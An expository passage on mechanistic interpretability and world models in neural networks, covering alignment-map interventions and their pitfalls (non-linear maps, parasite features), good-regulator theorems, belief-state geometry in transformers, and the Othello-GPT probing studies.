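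The researcher has to know which activations to swap. Networks rarely store a variable in a few dedicated units, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. Some of these numbers represent the first variable and others the second. The researcher swaps the numbers that represent one variable, applies the inverse map to recover activations, and runs the rest of the network. In distributed alignment search, the researcher trains the alignment map, with the network's weights fixed, so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps for which the outputs match.

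Most researchers allow only linear maps, usually rotations, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without the restriction.

### A map from any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that for any algorithm that solves a task and any network, there is an alignment map under which every swap gives the output that the algorithm predicts, provided that five assumptions hold:

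1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, as they almost always do in a transformer.
3. At every layer, each possible output results from at least one setting of the activations.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

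We can see why such a map exists by thinking of it as an enormous lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, the map can look up whether each pair matches and write the two results in separate places. After the swap in the table above, these places hold "no" and "no". The inverse map then only has to turn this combination into some activations that make the network answer "yes", and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. There are far more possible activations than inputs, so plenty of unused ones are available. If nothing is swapped, the inverse map returns the original activations, so the fifth assumption is needed to ensure that the network answers correctly.

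In this construction, the alignment map runs the algorithm. The network only needs to have some activations that lead to "yes" and others that lead to "no".

The experiments used non-linear maps built from reversible blocks like those of i-RevNet. One network had three layers of 16 units and had learned the matching task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the obvious algorithm fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which suggested where the network computes its variables. With non-linear maps, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the results no longer suggested a location. The largest non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

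Sutter and colleagues repeated this with Pythia language models, on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is the name that occurs only once. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. With non-linear maps, its accuracy was 100% on models with random weights, at every size tested from 31 to 410 million parameters. Maps also worked, though less perfectly, on the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

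The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes a network that solves the task, but the experiments suggest that the map can learn the task itself. For a network that does solve the task, the theorem guarantees that a map exists for any algorithm, but training hasn't always found one. A third algorithm for the matching task stores a copy of x₁ and computes everything else in one step, and no trained map got it above about 50%. The activations do seem to contain x₁, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small.

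This is the same dispute as the one over powerful probes, but about interventions. Tiago Pimentel, who in 2020 recommended using the most accurate probe, helped prove the theorem. A powerful probe gives a valid estimate of mutual information however much it learns. That defense doesn't apply to an alignment map that learns the task, because the purpose of a swap is to find out what the network does.

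### Three replies

One reply is that a map which works like a lookup table should fail on inputs it hasn't seen. This happened in the experiments with names, where accuracy was low when the test sentences used names missing from the map's training data. But ordinary test data isn't enough to detect such a map. All the accuracies above come from swaps that the maps hadn't been trained on, and the maps for the small network still did well. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that shouldn't affect the algorithm but would make a lookup table fail, as new names do.

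Another reply is to allow only linear maps. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. A large non-linear map was almost perfect throughout, even before the first step. The linear map's accuracy rose with the model's performance, as one would expect if it depended on something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say that they can't justify it formally, and the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model. Linear maps would also miss variables like the symbols that small recurrent networks store at different scales. Sutter and colleagues use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the choice between linear maps, which may miss what a network does, and unrestricted maps, which can find anything.

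In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply that the theorem is true but less damaging than it looks. They accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some alignment map exists, because we can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they hold that some true claims about which algorithm a network implements explain nothing.

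They illustrate this with a circuit for the matching task that has two internal variables. The first records whether the first pair matches. The second is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects and copies to the output. The circuit never computes whether the second pair matches, but this can be calculated from the two variables, since the second pair matches exactly when the first variable equals the final answer. An alignment map can therefore find the obvious algorithm in this circuit. But changing "the first pair matches" in the map's terms means rewriting how the circuit computes its answer, and most people would deny that the circuit really uses that algorithm.

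Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than just explain a fixed list of answers. Suppose a child solves the matching task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If we say she uses the obvious algorithm, we predict that she will also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, we were wrong about what she had learned. A map that works only on the inputs used to train it supports no such prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether language models would answer correctly on variants of a task, such as one that gave prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

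This view also affects when we can say that a network is in error. Suppose a network follows the obvious algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. We can say that it misrepresents that pair. But a slightly more complicated algorithm, with an exception for that pair, fits the network perfectly, and the network makes no mistake by that algorithm's standard. We can call the network's behavior an error only if we prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit, perhaps because it predicts more.

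Geiger and colleagues leave open which maps to allow and expect the answer to depend on the system and the task. They note that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, so linear maps are a reasonable default for now.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce variables that the network doesn't have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a thought experiment about a language model that writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. They add one neuron that is −1 when the subject is male and +1 when it is female, and connect it to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. They then propose an absurd algorithm, in which male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are".

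Suppose a direction in the activations controls the verb. Positive values give "are", negative values give "is", and the value is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman". With the useless neuron's value listed first, the activations are (−1, −0.5) for the man and (1, −0.5) for the woman. An alignment map can rotate these axes by 45° and use the diagonal, along which both numbers rise equally, as its variable. Copying the diagonal value from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 1 to both numbers and gives (0, 0.5). The second number is now positive, so the model writes "the man are". The opposite swap gives (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. Both results match the absurd algorithm, although gender has no effect on the verb in this model.

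Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. It joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a direction that steers the output, even though the network doesn't connect the two. They prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever both directions exist, aren't parallel, and separate the inputs clearly enough compared with the variation within each group. A similar theorem with stricter conditions holds for rotations. A parasite feature doesn't require useless neurons, because real networks have plenty of directions that distinguish inputs by properties irrelevant to the task, as Ravichander and colleagues found.

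They then looked for parasite features in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate all the activations and then apply a linear transformation to two of the resulting numbers. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, such a map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations had a weaker effect.

A second case is more worrying because it involves an algorithm that, unlike the first, someone might seriously propose. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that language models do this too. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations had failed to find a variable for the carried one. The more flexible maps seemed to find it. If they had, copying the variable's "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into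 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind worked well.

To see what the map had found, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activations to many points in the plane of the two transformed numbers and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal. Without intervention, both kinds of sums lay in the region where the answer did not change. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on subject-verb agreement. There, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively.

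Two other results support the same conclusion. The direction that distinguished carries could also be used to change the answer by amounts other than 10, whereas carrying a one changes it only by 10. Removing the whole plane lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The small drop isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

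The definition of a parasite feature is not entirely formal, because it requires the two directions to be "causally independent" and Sutter, Yao and colleagues give only sufficient conditions for this. An earlier dispute concerned a similar point. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can work by joining a direction with no effect on the output to one that is normally inactive, and called the result an illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that using directions with no downstream effect doesn't necessarily make an intervention misleading. *Parasite Features* treats the illusion as a special case, and attributes the fault to joining two things that are separate in the model.

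### What a convincing intervention needs

A successful swap shows that a researcher can control the output through some part of the activations. If the network controls its own output this way, each input's unaltered activations should already lie where the variable predicts, in the region that produces the network's actual answer. Swaps worked for both ordinary verb agreement and the carried one, but only verb agreement passes this test.

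The search for an alignment map needs controls as much as a probe does, because both are trained on the right answers. Researchers can run the same search on a network with random weights, and for an algorithm that the network is very unlikely to use, such as one that makes verbs agree with gender. If either control scores about as high as the real case, the real score is not evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm. Arora and colleagues have adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions. Researchers should also choose the kind of map before seeing the results, for a reason such as what the next layer can compute.

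Removing a variable can show whether the network depends on it, which swaps can't. The evidence is most convincing when removal does much more damage than removing random directions, and when restoring the property repairs the damage, as with parts of speech in BERT. If removal does no harm, the network may have a second copy of the variable, or a non-linear one that the method missed.

Even an intervention that passes all these tests may reveal only part of the computation. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on using the same analyses that overlook variables with little variance. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the output, so the one under study appears to be the only one. They recommend describing the network's full behaviour and then checking which parts the known variables fail to explain.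 In their example, the variable that dominates the last layer has no effect on one of the network's two answers, so a researcher who checked both answers would know something was missing.

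## Does optimal behaviour require an internal model?

Researchers use probes and interventions to examine one network at a time. Some theorists have tried to prove that no agent can perform certain tasks well without a model of its surroundings. If they are right, good performance on those tasks is evidence of a model. However, the theorems rely on very different definitions of a model, and in some of them the model is part of an observer's description of the agent.

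### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system in state s and a regulator that takes action r. The state and action together determine an outcome, z = ψ(r, s). Regulation succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible, so an optimal regulator minimises the outcome's entropy, H(Z).

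In any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator takes must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could shift a little probability towards the action whose outcome is already more common overall. This would make the outcomes more predictable and lower their entropy, so the regulator couldn't have been optimal. The regulator can therefore drop all but one action in each state without changing the outcomes, which leaves a function, r = h(s). Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and they call it a model because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping".

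Almost anything can meet that condition. If the outcome equals r whatever the state is, a regulator that always outputs 0 is optimal. Its h is constant, so its actions carry no information about the system. If the outcome is r − s, a regulator can keep it at zero by copying s. A piece of wire could do this, however complicated the process that produces s.

The theorem also assumes that the regulator can see the system's state, and it concerns only the regulator's output, not how the regulator computes it. Conant and Ashby note that an optimal regulator that is unnecessarily complicated need not be a model. They still concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment, but this doesn't follow from the existence of the mapping h.

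A recent version in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) connects the regulator and the world more closely, using mutual algorithmic information. This is roughly the length saved by producing two things with one program instead of two separate ones. Ruffini proves that the more a regulator simplifies the system's output, the more this favours pairs of world and regulator with high mutual algorithmic information. This is still only an amount of information, with no condition on its form.

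### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), John Wentworth looks for conditions under which a regulator must store a model. He first gives the regulator some data x instead of the state itself. The best action then depends on x only through the posterior P(s | x), the probability of each state s given the data. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes the same action for any two values of x with the same posterior. It behaves like a regulator that computes the posterior and acts on it, but a table with one action for each x could produce the same actions.

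The next change is to make the agent remember something before it knows what the decision will be:

1. The agent sees x and stores a memory, m(x).
2. It loses access to x. New data y arrive and determine which decision problem it faces.
3. It chooses an action using only m(x) and y.

Wentworth assumes that the agent chooses optimally and that its memory holds as little information as optimal choice allows. He also assumes that the possible problems are varied enough. For any two observations with different posteriors, at least one problem must have a different best choice under each. It follows that

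m(x) = m(x′) if and only if P(s | x) = P(s | x′)

If two observations lead to different posteriors, some decision problem has a different best choice for each, so an agent that stored both as the same memory would choose wrongly after at least one of them. If they lead to the same posterior, the same choices are best in every problem, so the agent doesn't need to remember which one it saw.

For example, suppose a robot sees one of four equally likely lights on a machine. Later it is asked either to guess whether the machine is faulty or to decide whether to repair it. A correct guess earns 1 point. Repairing the machine earns 1 point if it is faulty and loses 3 if it isn't.

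| Light | Probability of a fault | Best guess | Expected points from repair | Minimal memory | Encrypted memory | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | faulty | 0.6 | high | 7Q | red |
| Orange | 0.9 | faulty | 0.6 | high | 7Q | orange |
| Green | 0.6 | faulty | −0.6 | low | X2 | green |
| Blue | 0.6 | faulty | −0.6 | low | X2 | blue |

If the robot only had to guess, it could always say "faulty" and remember nothing. To make the repair decision, it must distinguish red and orange from green and blue. A minimal memory does not distinguish red from orange or green from blue, so it separates exactly two classes, which takes 1 bit.

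The encrypted memory also separates exactly these two classes. The robot needs the key when it chooses an action, but it performs just as well and stores no more information. Any other one-to-one relabelling would also satisfy the theorem, and Wentworth notes that the theorem does not specify how the posterior is encoded.

With only two classes, a simple threshold can tell the labels apart however the robot writes them. With more, the format can make a large difference. Suppose four posteriors are equally common, and compare two ways to store them as a pair of activations:

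| Probability of a fault | Memory A | Memory B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0.3 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 0.7 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 0.8 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

In memory A, the probability is exactly 0.2 + 0.5m₁ + 0.1m₂, so a linear probe can read it without error. In memory B, the best linear regression explains only 4% of the variance, because whether a fault is likely depends on the XOR of the two activations. Both memories hold the same 2 bits and satisfy the theorem, so we can infer from the theorem what the agent stores, but not whether a simple operation can read it.

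### Which premises fail for trained networks

Minimality is the first premise to fail. Without it, Wentworth's other premises imply only that different posteriors produce different memories. The memory then only has to be sufficient for the system's state, which is all Blackwell's theorem requires. A full copy of the data would meet this condition.

Ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for storing information. Networks keep information that their task doesn't need, such as tense, and transformers almost always keep the whole prompt. A transformer doesn't have to summarise what it has read before the question arrives, because its attention heads can attend to the activations for every earlier token. A recurrent network has to pass everything through a fixed number of activations, so it comes closer to Wentworth's set-up. But even one activation with unlimited precision could hold far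 more than the posterior.

Networks also make mistakes, and a nearly optimal agent can confuse similar posteriors without losing much. In the repair problem, the best choice changes when the probability of a fault is 0.75. An agent that treated 0.74 and 0.76 alike would lose only 0.04 points on one of them. The training problems may also not be varied enough. If they only involve guessing whether the machine is faulty, nothing makes the network distinguish 0.6 from 0.9.

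Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces optimality with low average regret. Regret here is how far an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible, as a share of the best. Suppose an agent has to bet on one of two outcomes, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If it picks the worse bet with probability w, its regret is

w × (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75w

Suppose that two histories call for opposite bets but leave the agent with the same memory. If the agent makes the right bet for the first history with probability q, it must make that same bet with probability q after the second. It is then wrong with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second, so the two regrets always add up to 0.75. An agent whose average regret over the two cases is below 0.375 must therefore have different memories after the two histories.

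This is a claim about the agent's internal state, and it allows for mistakes and random choices. But it requires only that the memory make the distinctions the bets depend on. Nayebi points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. He also proves that two agents with vanishing regret must make the same distinctions, up to an invertible recoding, but this again requires minimality.

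### Beliefs that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop both minimality and the requirement that the regulator see the system's state. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. The regulator succeeds if it keeps itself and its environment within a set of acceptable combinations of states. This requires a subset of these combinations, R, that the two never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret a regulator in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x.

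For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree per minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on when the temperature falls to 20 degrees and off when it reaches 24. Just before each one-degree change, the temperature is between 20 and 23 degrees if the heater is on, and between 21 and 24 if it is off. We can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20–23 degrees and "off" as the belief that it is at 21–24.

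The beliefs also change consistently. If the heater is on and the thermostat measures 22 degrees, an ideal reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 22. The thermostat stays on, so it still believes the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, which is less precise but true. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details in this way, but not to rule out anything its evidence leaves possible.

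The same theorem applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the world is in one of the states in R. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial. They contrast it with a detective's model, in which beliefs change in complicated ways as clues come in. In their view, the model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent, because the observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the set R. The agent's dynamics limit which interpretations are consistent, but the theorem doesn't show that anything inside the agent stands for the environment.

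### A model computed from behaviour

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model more strictly, as an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. They prove that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals and see which actions it chooses can compute such an estimate.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, but an outsider doesn't know the probability. The outsider asks the agent to press the button ten times and lets it choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen.

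| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

An optimal agent switches goals at r = 7, the median number of openings, so the outsider can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time without watching it. More presses give a more precise estimate, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole model.

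The theorem also covers agents that are not optimal. Let δ be the agent's maximum failure rate, meaning that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Let n be the greatest depth of its goals, that is, the number of steps they require in sequence. For n above 1, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. Rare events are harder to recover. If the true probability is 0.001, the bound at a depth of 101 is nearly 0.005, about five times the probability, so the agent may encode almost nothing about how often the event happens.

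The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent can see the state and doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state, and to agents that choose at random but always reach more than half of the best possible success rate.

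Whether optimal behaviour requires an internal model depends on how far ahead the agent's goals extend. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from an agent's choices, even optimal ones, if its goals concern only what happens immediately after its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

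They also tested the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to these agents. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, which suggests that the procedure doesn't require agents to be competent at every goal.

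An outsider can derive this model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues argue that the agent's activations must encode it too, because they determine its actions. This is true of the activations for all possible goals taken together, but the activations for any one goal need to determine only one choice. An agent could choose from a table that lists "more than r" for r = 0 to 6 and "at most r" for r = 7 to 10. An outsider could infer a probability of about 0.7 from the table, although no entry contains that number and the agent never calculates it. Richens and colleagues themselves say that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

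### What an agent has to remember

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that may be in any of several environments and isn't told which. Suppose that nearly optimal agents in two of the environments pass through the same state but need to take different actions there. They argue that if an agent is close enough to optimal in both, its memory at that state must differ, on average, between the two. Otherwise it would take the same actions equally often in both environments and do badly in at least one.

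A second theorem gives conditions under which the memory contains a transition model. If the memory is enough to predict the value of a rich set of test goals about the next state, then some function can recover the next-state probabilities from it, to within a bounded error. This premise assumes much of the conclusion, because a memory that implies a fair price for every bet on the next state already implies the probabilities. The theorem also places no restriction on the function that recovers them.

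Yamin and colleagues tested both ideas in a small maze. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the episodes, the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying them at the fork. The table shows how often each agent succeeded and how well a linear probe could tell whether the controls were swapped from the agent's activations when it returned to the fork. It also compares the error rate of a separate decoder, which predicted the next state at the fork from the agent's activations and action, with the error rate of always predicting the most common next state.

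| Agent | Success | Probe accuracy on later visits | Decoder error | Error of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Sees the last few states and actions | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent, sees states | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |

On the first visit to the fork, the probe did no better than chance for any agent, because the corridor gives no clue about the controls. Without such a clue, no agent in the maze can be as close to optimal as the first theorem requires, because the theorem compares each agent with one that acts as if it already knew the controls. That agent would take the correct arm at once and never return to the fork. The results on later visits therefore illustrate the idea behind the theorem more than they test it.

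Here the information is in the agent's internal state, as it is for Nayebi. But the first theorem requires only that the memories differ, and they could differ in any way. Experiments, rather than the theorem, showed that a linear probe could read the difference.

### Belief states in transformers

For some artificial data, researchers can calculate the exact posterior that an ideal predictor would have and look for it in a network's activations. They generate the data with a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and produces a token at each step. The ideal predictor's posterior over the hidden states is called the belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a list of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of producing token x and moving from each state to each other state, the belief state after seeing x is

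η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the probabilities so that the result sums to 1.

A belief state can contain more information than predicting the next token requires. For example, one process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. At the start, an observer who doesn't know the position in the pattern gives the next digit an even chance of being 0 or 1. After seeing "01", the observer knows that the next digit is the random one, so the chances are still even, but also knows that a 0 will follow it. The two belief states give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after.

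Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next token of such processes. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points form a fractal. A linear regression from the transformer's 64 final activations to the three probabilities reproduced this fractal, and it also worked on sequences left out of the regression. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression's predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it wasn't just a product of the transformer's design or starting weights.

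In Mess3, belief states and next-token probabilities determine each other linearly, so they can't be told apart in a transformer's representations. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which repeatedly produces two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

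However, no single layer represented these belief states linearly. The regression succeeded only when given the activations of every layer at once, and no single component of the transformer receives all of these as input. If explicit representation is judged by what is available to the next component, this is weaker evidence for it than the Mess3 result.

Optimal prediction doesn't require a network to represent belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It solves the XOR process perfectly without doing so. None of the theorems about good regulators or capable agents therefore implies linearity, though training tends to produce it.

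The first experiments used networks trained on a single process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to work out each process from the prompt. For each language model and process, linear probes on the best layer recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83–0.99.

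These scores overstate how much the models computed, because a belief state often depends mainly on the last few letters, which a probe may be able to read directly. When Balcells and colleagues used activations from sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, probes could still recover much of what the last 20 letters implied about the original process's hidden states. The extra accuracy on sequences from the original process is more convincing evidence. It appeared for most processes and tended to be larger where the theory predicted a larger difference. For two of the four families of processes, the activations also predicted belief states better than the true next-token probabilities did.

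Balcells and colleagues then changed the part of the activations that encoded the belief state at the last ten positions. The models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief state implied, while inserting random belief states had no such effect. This shows that the models use something in that part of the activations, but that could be just the next-token probabilities, which are weighted sums of the belief state's entries. In a further test, they changed the belief state without changing those probabilities. This affected later layers, but the researchers leave open whether it affects predictions beyond the next token.

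A model may represent other processes in other formats. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies Llama 3.2 as it reads numbers drawn from a normal distribution and learns to predict more of them. The paper finds that the model's internal estimate of the distribution has a complex geometry, which the usual linear account may not describe well.

Even linear representations of the same information can differ. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trains transformers on sequences produced by two interacting agents, and reports that they represent the belief state for each agent separately and linearly. If the first agent is in a certain state with probability p and the second with probability q, then under the paper's assumptions the probability that both are in those states is pq. This product is not a weighted sum of p and q, so a linear probe for the joint probability could fail even when separate probes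 for p and q succeed. A network that stored the joint probabilities instead would hold the same information, and either format is consistent with Wentworth's theorem.

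## What would show that a network has a world model?

When researchers design the process that generates the data, they can calculate belief states exactly. Most claims about world models have no such standard, and people use the phrase for anything from a rough map of place names to a full simulation of physics. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria that experiments can test. They look for a structure inside the network, while other researchers test only what a network does, and the two approaches can give different results for the same network.

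### A simple map to a simplified world

One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, w, is a living room. A camera, α, turns it into an image, the network's first layers, f₁, turn the image into activations, and the remaining layers, f₂, turn the activations into commands for the motors. A person could simplify the room to the robot's position on a floor plan, φ(w). The layer contains a world model if a simple map, g, gets the same position from the activations:

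g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

This only has to hold approximately. The researcher must limit both g and φ to functions chosen in advance, such as weighted sums for g, for the same reason that probes and alignment maps need limits. When the world is too complicated to describe mathematically, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest limiting φ to functions that a person can understand.

Even with these limits, a layer can satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons, so they add further conditions. A world model is learned if no equally simple function h of the input x gives the same result:

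h(x) = g(f₁(x)) for no simple h

Word statistics can cause a failure here, since they already contain a rough map of the world, as the comparison with Llama-2 showed. A less obvious failure involves measurements over time. Suppose a weight bounces on a spring, and a network receives only its position x at regular intervals Δ. A linear probe then finds the weight's velocity v in the activations, though nobody gave the network any velocities. But if the spring always oscillates at the same rate ω, the velocity is a weighted sum of the last two positions:

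v = ω (xₜ cos ωΔ − xₜ₋₁) / sin ωΔ

A linear probe could have read it from the input. The mathematician Floris Takens proved a much more general result around 1980. If n numbers describe the state of a smooth system, then 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the state, up to a smooth and reversible distortion. A network that seems to have recovered hidden variables may therefore just be passing on its input. But if g has to be linear and the distortion isn't, a network that removes the nonlinearity has done more than pass on its input, and it meets the condition.

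Suppose a simple function g computes a world model from a network's activations z, and f₂ computes the output from z. The world model is emergent if no equally simple function h computes it from the output, meaning that no such h satisfies h(f₂(z)) = g(z). A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative fails this test because the task forces the layer before the output to contain the sentiment. By contrast, a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had one unit that tracked sentiment, although the network output only a character.

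The last condition is that the model be causal. Let k be a function that picks out some aspect of the output, such as whether the text is positive. The model is causal if its state determines that aspect:

k(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)) for some function φ₂

A network fails if the world model is in one half of its activations and the later layers read only the other half. Ordinary inputs may not reveal this failure, because both halves can carry the same information. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore recommend testing the equation on activations that no input produces, which requires an intervention and is subject to the limits of interventions. Radford and colleagues intervened in this way when they fixed the sentiment unit at one value to generate negative reviews and at another to generate positive ones.

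They call a world model causally complete if it determines the network's whole output, and they expect to find one only in small artificial tasks. In a general-purpose system, they think one can hope at most for a local world model, which holds for some inputs but not others.

The criteria leave out the effects of actions. A vacuum cleaner could meet all of them by representing where it is, without representing where it would be after turning left. Richens and colleagues' definition covers only those effects. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave actions to future work. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on the question in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They report that the network in the chess program Leela represents the best future moves, and that its choice in certain positions depends heavily on these representations.

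### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello is the most studied test case. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change discs far away, so working out the board position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

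In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the earlier ones. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and nothing in its input indicated that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It hadn't simply memorised games, because a new network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

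They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest probe error across layers for each of three versions of the network.

| Othello-GPT | Linear probe | Small non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe might have read the list of moves and worked out the board itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the result didn't impress her at first for this reason. The top row partly addresses this concern, because the same kind of probe did badly on a network with random weights, which almost certainly keeps the whole list of moves. But training might have made the moves, as well as the board, easier to read.

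The interventions are stronger evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished games, chose a square in each, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it left out. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per game, while the original predictions would have averaged 2.68. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No such boards were in the network's training data, so it couldn't have memorised the right moves for them.

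### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was non-linear "in an essential way". A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" and "white". With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy in the best layer, slightly higher than the 98.7% non-linear probes reached with the original labels.

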